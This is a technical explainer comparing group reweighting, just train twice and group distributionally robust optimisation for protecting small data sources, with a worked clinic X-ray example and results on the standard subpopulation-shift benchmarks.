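# Protecting small groups in models trained on heterogeneous data sources: group reweighting, just train twice and group distributionally robust optimisation compared

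## Why pooled training can fail a small source

Machine learning models often train on data pooled from many sources, which may be places, institutions, languages or datasets. A model that reads chest X-rays may learn from several hospitals, a speech recogniser from dozens of languages, and a land-use classifier from satellite images of every continent. Sources seldom contribute equally, and a model can do well on the pool as a whole while doing badly on a source that supplied few examples. Accuracy can differ widely even between continents. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying such problems, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe a land-use classifier that got 55.3% of test images right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

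Three widely used remedies change what training minimises. Group reweighting gives more weight to examples from small groups, so that every group has the same total weight. Just train twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, whatever their source. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Which of them helps, if any, depends on why the model fails on the small source.

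### What standard training minimises

Training scores each prediction with a loss, a number that is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows as the answer gets worse. Under the common log loss, a model that gives probability p to the correct label has a loss of −ln p. That is 0.01 at a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all n training examples:

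J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as an X-ray, and yᵢ is its correct label. The formula does not include the source of each example.

Suppose three sources supply X-rays for a model that detects pneumonia. Hospital A contributes 9,000, hospital B contributes 980 and clinic C contributes 20. Sorting the 10,000 terms of the sum by source gives:

average loss = 0.900 × (loss on A) + 0.098 × (loss on B) + 0.002 × (loss on C)

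Clinic C has 0.2% of the total weight, and its results have equally little effect on average accuracy. A model that is right on 95% of A's patients, 90% of B's and 40% of C's has an average accuracy of 94.4%. Correcting all twelve of its mistakes at clinic C would raise the average by 0.12 percentage points.

Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group, or 40% in the example. A group is any subset of the data that researchers choose in advance to measure separately.

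### Four causes of poor performance

The size of a source is not enough to predict how well a model will do on it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for white patients.

Chen and colleagues split a group's expected error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the typical trained model's error relative to the best possible prediction. Variance is the error that comes from having drawn one training set rather than another. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction. For small sources, it helps to distinguish four causes by dividing bias into conflicts between sources and misleading cues, because these call for different treatment.

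The simplest reason is that fitting the small source barely reduces the average error. Suppose clinic C has an old machine that produces darker images, and the model is just a single brightness threshold. The threshold that suits the two hospitals gets 10 of the clinic's 20 patients wrong. Another threshold would get all 20 right but add 50 mistakes among the hospitals' 9,980 patients. Minimising the average error selects the first threshold because it makes 40 fewer mistakes overall. Putting more weight on the clinic's patients can reverse that choice. A more flexible model can avoid the trade-off by handling dark images separately.

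Pooled training can also fail a small source through a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in most of the training data but not in some groups. Suppose technicians at A and B put a marker on the films of patients with pneumonia, while staff at C mark the films of healthy patients. A model that uses only the marker is right on 9,980 of the 10,000 films and wrong on all 20 from C. Unlike in the threshold example, one model could serve all three sources if it relied on the appearance of the lungs. But training puts little pressure on the model to do so, because the marker already predicts the label correctly for 99.8% of the films. Giving more weight to the examples that break the pattern helps.

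*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) treats the general case, in which a two-valued cue matches the label throughout one population and contradicts it throughout another. Each population has equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If the first population makes up a share ρ of the pool, the correlation between cue and label is ρ × 1 + (1 − ρ) × (−1) = 2ρ − 1, which is 0.996 at the example's share of 0.998. As ρ grows, the best model's loss on the second population minus its loss on the first never decreases. Let f be a best model at one share and g a best model at a higher share. Each model's weighted loss at its own share is no higher than the other's at that share. Adding these two inequalities and cancelling terms shows that the gap under g is at least as large as the gap under f. This argument does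 not depend on the cue, so it also applies to the brightness threshold.

The data source can itself be a misleading cue. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, include a pneumonia dataset that combines X-rays from a Boston hospital with X-rays from Stanford. By design, 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford, so a model can score well by recognising the site. The smallest combination of site and diagnosis has 574 of the 338,134 training images, or 0.2%. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, explain that when data come from different parts of the world, ERM can underfit the useful features of under-represented regions or overfit to spurious features of over-represented ones.

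A small source may also have too few observations to distinguish a real pattern from chance. Suppose that a certain shadow on the lung means pneumonia at clinic C but is harmless elsewhere. If four of the clinic's 20 patients have the shadow and three of those four are ill, the pattern may be real, but it may also be luck, since a fair coin gives at least three heads in four tosses 31% of the time. Extra weight makes these four patients count for more in the loss but adds no observations. Koh and colleagues encountered this limit in a dataset of microscope images of four types of human cell. The rarest type appeared in only 3 of the 33 training experiments, and accuracy on it was lower. They chose not to score models by their worst cell type because so little data made that hard to pose as a tractable problem.

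A shortage of training examples from a group shows up as a generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new examples from that group and its loss on the group's training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) measured this gap using accuracy instead of loss, for a model that classified bird photographs. Accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test images in the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and by 1.0 point in the largest, which had 3,498.

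The usual way to narrow the gap is regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Common forms are a penalty on large weights and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete. Regularisation addresses the shortage of observations, but it can bring back the first problem, the small group's tiny share of the loss. A regularised model has to leave some training examples wrong, and under ERM those tend to be the ones that affect the average loss least. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model on celebrity photographs with a strong penalty on large weights, it got 95.7% of its training images right overall, but only 40.4% in its worst group.

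Finally, the source's labels may be noisy. If whoever labels the clinic's X-rays gets one in four wrong at random, even a perfect reader of X-rays would agree with only 75% of the labels. The lowest log loss any model could reach there, called the irreducible loss, is about 0.56. Weighting cannot lower it, and a method that concentrates on high losses may end up emphasising wrong labels. Better labels would help. Uninformative inputs have a similar effect, which can be remedied by taking additional measurements. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, equalising their expected error requires either new information or more error than the best possible model would make.

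Khani and Liang (2019) show in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features can also produce unequal losses between groups, even with unlimited data for both. On three real datasets, the noise increased the difference in loss when the groups had different distributions but not when their distributions were similar.

In practice the causes overlap, and a high error at clinic C is not enough to tell them apart. A high loss on the clinic's own training examples points towards too little weight, a misleading cue or bad labels. A low training loss with many errors on new patients suggests too few observations, or a model that generally follows the misleading cue and has memorised the exceptions. Learning curves can also help. Chen and colleagues model a group's error as α n^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples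 from the group. The first term shrinks as data accumulates, but δ, which combines noise and lasting bias, does not. If β is 0.5, the first term is about 21 times as large at 20 examples as at 9,000.

They used such curves to estimate the effect of more data. The squared error in predicting ratings from book reviews was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the difference. They also warn that δ is hard to estimate at realistic sample sizes because the first term dominates. An estimate from 20 examples would be close to a guess.

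### Sources and label-attribute groups

In the running example, the groups are the sources. Most tests of the three methods instead define each group as a combination of a label and an attribute, such as "blond" and "male". The attribute usually correlates with the label in the training data but predicts the wrong label in the rarer combinations.

The difference affects what worst-group accuracy measures. Suppose 15 of clinic C's 20 patients are healthy and 5 have pneumonia. A model that predicts "healthy" for every patient scores 75% on the clinic as a whole, although it misses every case of pneumonia. Dividing the clinic by diagnosis exposes this failure, because the model scores 100% on the healthy group and 0% on the pneumonia group, but it also splits the 20 patients into groups of 15 and 5.

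*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) separates datasets with spurious correlations from those in which a subpopulation is merely rare, such as a collection with many photographs and few cartoons of the same kinds of object. Yang and colleagues similarly class a rare source as attribute imbalance, which need not involve a spurious correlation. They compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. Without group labels, the methods consistently improved on ERM for spurious correlations and rare labels, but helped little with attribute imbalance. A good result on label-attribute groups is therefore weak evidence that a method will help a clinic that differs from the others only in having sent few X-rays.

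### The four standard benchmarks

Four datasets recur in the comparisons, and all four use label-attribute groups. The counts below are for training examples.

| Benchmark | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
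| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |
| CivilComments, coarse version | Toxic comment or not | Any of eight identities mentioned | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mentioned (4.7%) |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The validation set, used to choose training settings, and the test set both split each kind evenly between land and water backgrounds. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) still uses the dataset because its training data are skewed and its test data are more balanced.

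The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same counts. The table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) swaps both the birds and the backgrounds, so it lists the 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds on water. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the error, which is easy to miss because, in the swapped table, 95% of the images still have a bird on its matching background.

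Idrissi and colleagues found that 24.2% of the women in the training set of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men. A model that never calls a man blond therefore classifies 98% of the men correctly. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the contradictions with words such as "no" and "never", so 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the other pairs.

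In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, mentions of certain identities correlate with toxicity. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) points out that ERM models therefore tend to do poorly on harmless comments that mention those identities. Koh and colleagues list 448,000 comments across all splits and evaluate 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with the two labels. A coarser version, which Idrissi and colleagues used to train group DRO, records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Yang and colleagues count 148,304 training examples, with 1,003 in the smallest group.

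Unlike clinic C, which has 20 observations, these groups are small mainly as a share of the data. In three of the four benchmarks, the smallest group has more than a thousand examples, enough for a model to learn much of the group's own pattern once training gives the group weight. Only Waterbirds has a smallest group close to clinic C's size, with 56 waterbirds on land.

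## Giving every source equal weight in the training loss

Group reweighting averages the loss twice, first over the examples in each group and then over the groups. With m groups, of which group g has n_g examples, training minimises:

J(θ) = (1/m) Σ_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Each example in group g has weight 1/(m·n_g), whereas ERM gives every example 1/n. A group's weights add up to 1/m, however many examples it has. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) instead divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data and averages over all examples. This makes the loss m times as large, so the same model minimises both versions.

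With sources as the groups, the running example has m = 3:

| Source | Examples | Weight per example | Compared with ERM | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 9,000 | 1/27,000 | 0.37 times | 90% → 33.3% |
| Hospital B | 980 | 1/2,940 | 3.4 times | 9.8% → 33.3% |
| Clinic C | 20 | 1/60 | 167 times | 0.2% → 33.3% |

One patient from clinic C now counts as much as 450 from hospital A, which is enough to reverse the choice of brightness threshold in the earlier example. The threshold that suits the hospitals misclassifies 10 clinic patients, with a total weight of 10/60, or 0.17. The alternative adds 50 mistakes at the hospitals, with a total weight of only 50/2,940, or 0.02, even if all of them are at hospital B.

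The weights depend on how researchers define the groups. If they split every source by diagnosis, m becomes 6. Each of the clinic's 5 patients with pneumonia then has weight 1/30 and each of its 15 healthy patients 1/90, instead of 1/60 for all of them.

### Weighting, balanced sampling and subsampling

There are three common ways to implement group reweighting. The most direct is to multiply each example's loss by its weight. Balanced sampling, a form of resampling, leaves the loss unchanged but changes how often training uses each example. For each draw, the training program picks a source with equal probability, then picks a random example from it. Subsampling discards random examples until every source is as small as the smallest, then runs ERM on what is left. Idrissi and colleagues discard the examples once, before training starts. They also test balanced sampling but call it reweighting,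 so you can't always tell from a method's name which implementation a paper used.

Weighting and balanced sampling have the same objective. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the program draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient, which shows how the batch's loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss. Under weighting, a draw from the pool is a clinic patient with probability 0.002, and that patient's loss is multiplied by 167. Under balanced sampling, the probability is 1/3 and the loss counts once. The probability times the weight is 1/3 in both cases. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods have the same loss over the full dataset and the same expected gradient.

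Individual steps can differ greatly, however. With weighting, 89% of batches of 60 contain no clinic patient. When a batch does contain one, that patient's large weight causes a large change in the parameters. A balanced batch of 60 has about 20 draws from the clinic, none with a large weight.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020) calculate the difference in gradient noise between resampling and weighting in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. Let a_g be the share of the loss that group g should have and f_g its share of the data. The average squared size of a one-example gradient is a sum over groups, in which group g's own average squared size is multiplied by a_g under resampling and by a_g²/f_g under weighting. For the three sources, these factors add up to 1 under resampling and to 0.12 + 1.13 + 55.56 = 56.8 under weighting. If gradients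 are about the same size in every group, weighting therefore makes the average squared gradient about 57 times as large as resampling does, almost entirely because of clinic C.

Such noise can carry training away from a good solution. An and colleagues construct a loss with two valleys, one for each of two groups. The group that should have 60% of the weight supplies only 10% of the data. At a learning rate, or step size, of 0.5, weighted training started near the bottom of the better valley but moved to the worse one within a few steps. Resampled training stayed in the better valley. If the two groups should count almost equally, weighted training is stable in the better valley only when the learning rate times (1 + f_large/f_small) is at most about 4. With 9,980 hospital patients and 20 from the clinic, this limits the learning rate to 0.008, compared with about 2 under resampling. The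 exact limits apply only to this artificial loss, but in general, weighted training on very unequal sources needs smaller steps or larger batches.

Li and colleagues observed the same difference in translation models. They trained one on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs. The variance of the gradient's size across batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with sampling. The model learned faster with sampling, though both methods reached the same validation loss after enough training. However, when they paired Romanian with French and sampled Romanian heavily, the model learned Romanian so quickly that it overfitted before it had finished learning French. Clinic C would be a more extreme case, because in 9,000 balanced draws each of its patients comes up about 150 times, while most of hospital A's patients do not come up at all.

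Subsampling avoids both large weights and heavy repetition, but it discards most of the data. In the running example, it keeps 20 patients from each source and drops 9,940 of the 10,000. On Waterbirds, it keeps 224 of 4,795 images. Training is faster on the smaller dataset. Idrissi and colleagues report 5 minutes per epoch with subsampling and 33 with balanced sampling. Subsampling can also score well on the standard benchmarks, partly because weights lose much of their effect in a model that fits all its training examples.

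### Effective sample size

Equal weights make the fitted model depend heavily on a few observations. The effective sample size puts a number on this. The average of N independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/N. A weighted average whose weights add up to 1 has variance σ² Σwᵢ², so it is as precise as a plain average of 1/Σwᵢ² measurements. Under group reweighting, group g contributes n_g × 1/(m·n_g)² to the sum of squared weights, which gives:

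effective sample size = m² / Σ_g (1/n_g)

For the three sources, the effective sample size is 9 / (1/9,000 + 1/980 + 1/20), or about 176, compared with 10,000 under ERM. Clinic C's term makes up 98% of the denominator. Unlimited data from both hospitals would raise the effective sample size only to 180, whereas another 20 patients from the clinic would raise it to 344. Weighting still makes better use of the hospitals' data than subsampling, which leaves 60 patients, 20 from each source.

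When CelebA's four groups count equally, its effective sample size is about 20,200, or an eighth of its 162,770 images. This is a smaller proportional loss than in the clinic data, and a method that works on CelebA has far more data to learn from than one that has to rely on clinic C.

The same formula describes the variance of a fitted model in a simple case. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-Population Shifts*, analyse a linear regression in which groups differ only in their average outcome. If group g has a share p_g of the total weight, variance adds approximately this much to the expected squared error:

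variance term = σ² × (number of coefficients) × Σ_g (p_g²/n_g)

With equal shares, the last factor is one over the effective sample size. Equal weights therefore make the variance about 57 times that of ERM, and the typical random error in a coefficient about 7.5 times as large. If clinic C had sent a different 20 patients, the fitted model could have been quite different, for hospital A's patients as well as clinic C's. The formula is only a rough guide for neural networks.

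The factor of 57 is the same as for the gradient noise because both come from the sum of squared weights. Balanced sampling removes the extra gradient noise, but it doesn't reduce the variance of the fitted model, which comes from having only 20 patients.

### Choosing weaker weights

Because of this variance, weights that make every source count equally are often too strong for a limited sample, even when the aim is the lowest average loss across sources. Holstege and colleagues derive the best compromise for their regression with two groups. Let p_train be the small group's share of the data and p_target the share it should have in the final average. The expected error is lowest when the group's share of the training weight is:

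p* = (p_target + η·p_train) / (1 + η), where η = σ² × (number of coefficients) / [n × D² × p_train × (1 − p_train)]

D is the difference between the groups' average outcomes for otherwise identical cases. The best share lies between the target share and the share in the data. It moves towards the share in the data when the outcomes are noisy, the model has many coefficients, the small group has few observations or the groups are similar.

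Suppose the clinic's 20 patients should count as much as the hospitals' 9,980 combined, so p_target is 0.5. Let the noise variance and D both be 1, and let the model have ten coefficients. Then η is 0.50 and the best share for the clinic is 33%. The expected squared error, excluding irreducible noise, is 0.50 under ERM, 0.38 with equal weights and 0.33 with the best weights. Equal weights give the clinic too much weight here, but they still do much better than ERM. If the clinic had sent 2,000 patients, its best share would be 49.8%, and the correction would hardly matter.

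Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive a formula of the same form for a wider class of regularised models by minimising an upper bound on the error. If both groups have the same best model, extra weight only adds variance, so ERM is better. For other cases, they suggest trying eleven evenly spaced settings between the target share and the share in the data, and keeping the one with the lowest weighted loss on held-out examples. This is hard to do for clinic C, because if a fifth of the data were held out, a large part of that loss would depend on four patients.

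Temperature sampling, which Li and colleagues use for languages, is a common way to set intermediate weights. It draws from source g with probability proportional to n_g^(1/τ). The temperature τ is 1 for sampling in proportion to size, and higher values move the probabilities towards equality. For the three sources, it gives:

| Temperature | Clinic C's share | Weight of a clinic patient relative to one from A | Effective sample size |
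|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 21 | 5,689 |
| 5 | 15.2% | 133 | 769 |
| Infinite | 33.3% | 450 | 176 |

At a temperature of 2, clinic C has 17 times its original share, while the effective sample size falls by less than half. Most of the precision is lost in the last steps towards equal weighting. Li and colleagues also vary the temperature during training, starting at 5 to learn the small languages quickly, then dropping to 1 to limit overfitting.

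Holstege and colleagues instead learn the weights from data. They hold out part of the training set and start from the standard weights. At each step, they fit the model, calculate how a small change in each group's weight would affect the held-out loss, and adjust the weights to reduce that loss. After 100 or 200 steps, they keep the weights with the lowest held-out loss. The held-out loss still weights the groups by their target shares, so the overall objective is unchanged.

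Each step requires refitting the model, which takes a lot of computation for a full neural network. The experiments therefore use last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer of a trained network, here as a logistic regression. For group reweighting, learned weights raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, from 82.6% to 85.4% on Waterbirds, from 85.7% to 87.0% on CelebA, and from 72.1% to 76.1% on a smaller, two-label version of MultiNLI. The worst group improved even though the procedure minimised average loss across groups.

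They also applied the idea to four other methods, including subsampling, JTT and group DRO. The measure that the weights were meant to improve rose significantly, at the lenient 10% level, in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset. The two clear failures were both on CelebA. JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.6%. Learning how much of each group to keep in subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 83.3% and left average accuracy almost unchanged.

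As the theory predicts, learned weights were more useful when data was scarce, up to a point. On CelebA, the gain over standard group reweighting was largest with about 10% of the data and smaller with 5%, probably because the held-out set had become too small to choose weights reliably. This suggests that the method would struggle with 20 observations, when standard weights are also least reliable. The accuracy gains do not prove that weaker weights are always better, since the procedure can raise or lower a group's weight.

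Stronger weights than usual can in fact be best when the aim is to protect the worst-off group. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study last-layer retraining with two classes, one rarer than the other, whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. They derive the weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal. Take a rare class with a fifth of the examples, and a layer with one parameter for every five examples. The usual inverse-frequency weight is 4, but the weight that equalises the errors is 7. In one of their illustrations, where the class centres lie four standard deviations apart, their equations give these error rates:

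| Training | Rare class | Common class | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Increasing the weight from 4 to 7 barely helps the rare class and raises the average error. The usual weight provides nearly all the benefit, and whether it is too weak or too strong depends on which error matters more. Subsampling equalises the errors mainly by making the common class worse. It leaves too little data for the number of parameters, and this disadvantage shrinks as the amount of data grows.

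### Separating loss weights from sampling weights

In balanced sampling, a source's share of the draws also sets its influence on the model. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, separate the two by giving each source a loss weight, which determines how much it counts in the objective, and a sampling weight, which determines how many of its examples go into each batch. To keep these weights independent, they average the gradient within each source before applying the loss weights. Drawing more patients from clinic C then makes its gradient estimate more precise without giving the clinic more influence.

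Gradient noise is lowest when the number of examples drawn from each source is proportional to its loss weight times the spread of its gradients. If all sources have equal loss weights and equal spread, this is balanced sampling. A source of near-duplicates needs fewer draws because their gradients are similar.

Salmani and colleagues consider loss weights in a linear regression where every source follows the same underlying relation but has a different amount of label noise. The most precise estimate weights each observation in inverse proportion to its source's noise variance. A small source with noisy labels should therefore count for less per observation, whereas group reweighting would make it count for more. If the noise is the same in every source, every observation should count equally, as in ERM. The rule does not apply when the clinic's patients follow a different relation, because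 discounting them would make it harder for the model to learn that difference.

In one experiment, one source had 20 times the noise variance of the other and much larger inputs, which spread out its gradients. The best results came from drawing more examples from the noisy source while giving it less weight in the loss. In a separate test, multiplying the sampling and loss weights together and using the product only for sampling did worse than keeping them separate. However, on a set of handwritten digits where half the images had 20% of their labels changed, adjusting the loss weights helped but adjusting the sampling did not, apparently because the gradients had a similar spread in both halves. These tests used small models and varied noise and spread rather than the number of observations, so they provide little evidence about a source as small as clinic C.

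The distinction also helps to avoid correcting for size twice, which happens if a program samples the sources equally and also multiplies each loss by its inverse-frequency weight. One patient from clinic C then counts 450 × 450, or 202,500, times as much as one from hospital A, and the clinic has 98% of the total weight.

### Equal weight does not mean equal loss

Group reweighting minimises the average of the groups' losses, which can be low even when one group's loss is high. Suppose one model has losses of 0.10 at each hospital and 0.70 at clinic C, while another has 0.35 everywhere. The first model has the lower average, 0.30 against 0.35, so it is the better one under group reweighting, even though a log loss of 0.70 is no better than giving both diagnoses a probability of 50%. Equal weight means only that lowering the clinic's loss by 0.1 reduces the average as much as lowering one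 hospital's loss by 0.1. If the clinic's cases are harder, its loss will usually stay higher.

Increasing the clinic's weight further does not always close the gap. In the setting that Stromberg and colleagues analyse, a weight can equalise the classes' errors only if the layer has fewer than twice as many inputs as the rare class has examples, so fewer than 40 inputs for 20 examples. Beyond that limit, the rare class has the higher error whatever its weight.

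A low loss on the clinic's 20 training patients also doesn't guarantee a low loss on its next patients. In the image experiments by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, large models trained with group reweighting made no training errors but had their highest test error on the smallest groups. On CelebA, that error exceeded 60%.

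## Just train twice: upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Group reweighting needs a group label for every training example. Hospitals usually record where an X-ray came from, but other labels can be expensive. To reweight CivilComments by group, for example, someone would have to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Liu and colleagues designed just train twice (JTT) for such cases. It upweights the training examples that a first model gets wrong.

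JTT also changes the weights in the training loss, but a source gains weight only if the first model misclassifies its examples more often than average. JTT uses no source labels in training and does not give sources equal influence.

### The algorithm

JTT has two settings of its own: the length of the first training run, T, and the upweighting factor, λ.

1. Train a first model with ERM for T steps. Liu and colleagues count T in epochs, or passes through the training data.
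2. Run this model on the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples form the error set, E.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on this set with ERM.

The final model therefore minimises:

J(θ) = λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary ERM. The method relies on the tendency of briefly trained models to learn the easy pattern first, such as the link between water and waterbirds, and to get the exceptions wrong. A large network trained for long enough would fit the exceptions too, leaving the error set empty.

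Liu and colleagues choose T and λ to maximise the final model's worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so that set still needs group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) objects that evaluations of many such methods assume the relevant groups are known in advance.

Some later papers describe JTT differently from the original. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) presents it as inferring group labels and then applying group DRO, but the original method never minimises a worst-group loss. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) averages the loss separately over the error set and the remaining examples before applying λ, which changes what λ means. On Waterbirds, a λ of 100 would give the error set 99% of the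 total weight under this formula, compared with 85% under the original.

### How much weight each group receives

Suppose the first model misclassifies a share e_g of group g and a share e of the whole training set. Under JTT, the group's share of the total weight is:

share of weight = (n_g/n) × [1 + (λ − 1)e_g] / [1 + (λ − 1)e]

As λ grows, the last factor approaches e_g/e. Liu and colleagues call this ratio enrichment because it also equals the group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. JTT thus corrects for differences in error rate but not in size. If two sources have the same error rate and one has ten times as many examples, the larger source gets ten times the total weight.

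On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the smallest group, for a recall of 87.5%. These images made up 19.1% of the error set (its precision), so the set contained about 257 images. The other counts below come from the reported enrichments of 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land, and are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The JTT column uses λ = 100, the value Liu and colleagues selected for this dataset.

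| Group | Training images | In the error set | Weight under ERM | Weight under JTT | Equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 3.8% | 23% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% | 25% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% | 25% |

The smallest group's share rises from 1.2% to 16%, but no value of λ could raise it above 19.1%, its share of the error set. Almost half the weight goes to waterbirds on water, even though their background matches their label and ERM already classifies 96.3% of them correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that these images enter the error set because waterbirds overall are relatively rare, at 23% of the training images.

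The next table shows the same calculation for the worst group on each benchmark, the one on which ERM had the lowest test accuracy.

| Benchmark | Worst group | T (epochs) | λ | Recall | Precision | Share of data | Weight under JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 60 | 100 | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 16% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1 | 50 | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 8% |
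| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 2 | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 2 | 6 | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 3% |

On CelebA, the enrichment was 10.44 for blond men, 5.42 for blond women, and below 0.4 for both groups without blond hair. Blond women make up about three quarters of the error set because they far outnumber blond men.

On MultiNLI, the error set contained about 30% of the training data, so the extra weight was spread over many examples. Enrichment ranged from 0.19 for contradictions with a negation word, where the word points to the correct label, to 2.2 for neutral pairs with a negation word. Upweighting raised the share of the total weight on these neutral pairs only from 1.0% to 1.7%, whereas weighting the six groups equally would have raised it to 16.7%.

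The CivilComments error set depends little on identity. Enrichment was between 8.48 and 8.58 for toxic comments about each of the eight identities, and between 0.03 and 0.09 for harmless ones. These figures imply that the first model called nearly everything harmless, misclassifying about 96% of the toxic comments in these groups and at most about 1% of the harmless ones. JTT then came close to giving all toxic comments six times the weight. It gave almost no extra weight to harmless comments that mention Black people, although ERM got only 74.6% of those right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that label balancing is also effective on this dataset, with worst-group accuracy comparable to group DRO's.

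### Which examples matter

Liu and colleagues tested whether the particular images in the Waterbirds error set mattered, or only how many came from each group. When they replaced each image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The test is less informative about waterbirds on land than about the other groups, which had many more images to choose from. The error set already contained 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, and the replacements had to come from the same 56.

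The mix of groups matters much more. Removing all waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. In another test, Liu and colleagues divided the images only by whether the bird matched its background, and replaced error-set images with random ones of the same kind. Replacing the matching images reduced worst-group accuracy significantly, probably because it removed most of the extra weight on the rarer label. By the counts above, about 136 of the 140 matching images in the error set were waterbirds, but a random draw of 140 would contain only about 32.

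For the same reason, upweighting the examples that contradict the spurious correlation is not enough. When Liu and colleagues did this using the true group labels, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. JTT seems to work mainly by producing a useful mix of groups. When the sources are already known, group reweighting can set that mix directly.

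### Choosing T and keeping the error set fixed

The mix depends on T, the number of epochs for which the first model is trained. Qiu and colleagues note that the error set approaches the whole training set if T is too small and the empty set if T is too large. At both extremes every example has the same weight, so JTT reduces to ERM. Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and dropped on either side.

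Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set while the final model was training. They trained the first model for 50 epochs, then replaced the error set with the final model's mistakes every K epochs, retuning the other settings for each K. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with K = 10, 72.1% with K = 20, 86.8% with K = 30 and 88.6% with K = 50. Updating every 10 or 20 epochs was clearly harmful, but updating every 30 or 50 did about as well as keeping the error set fixed, which gave 86.7%.

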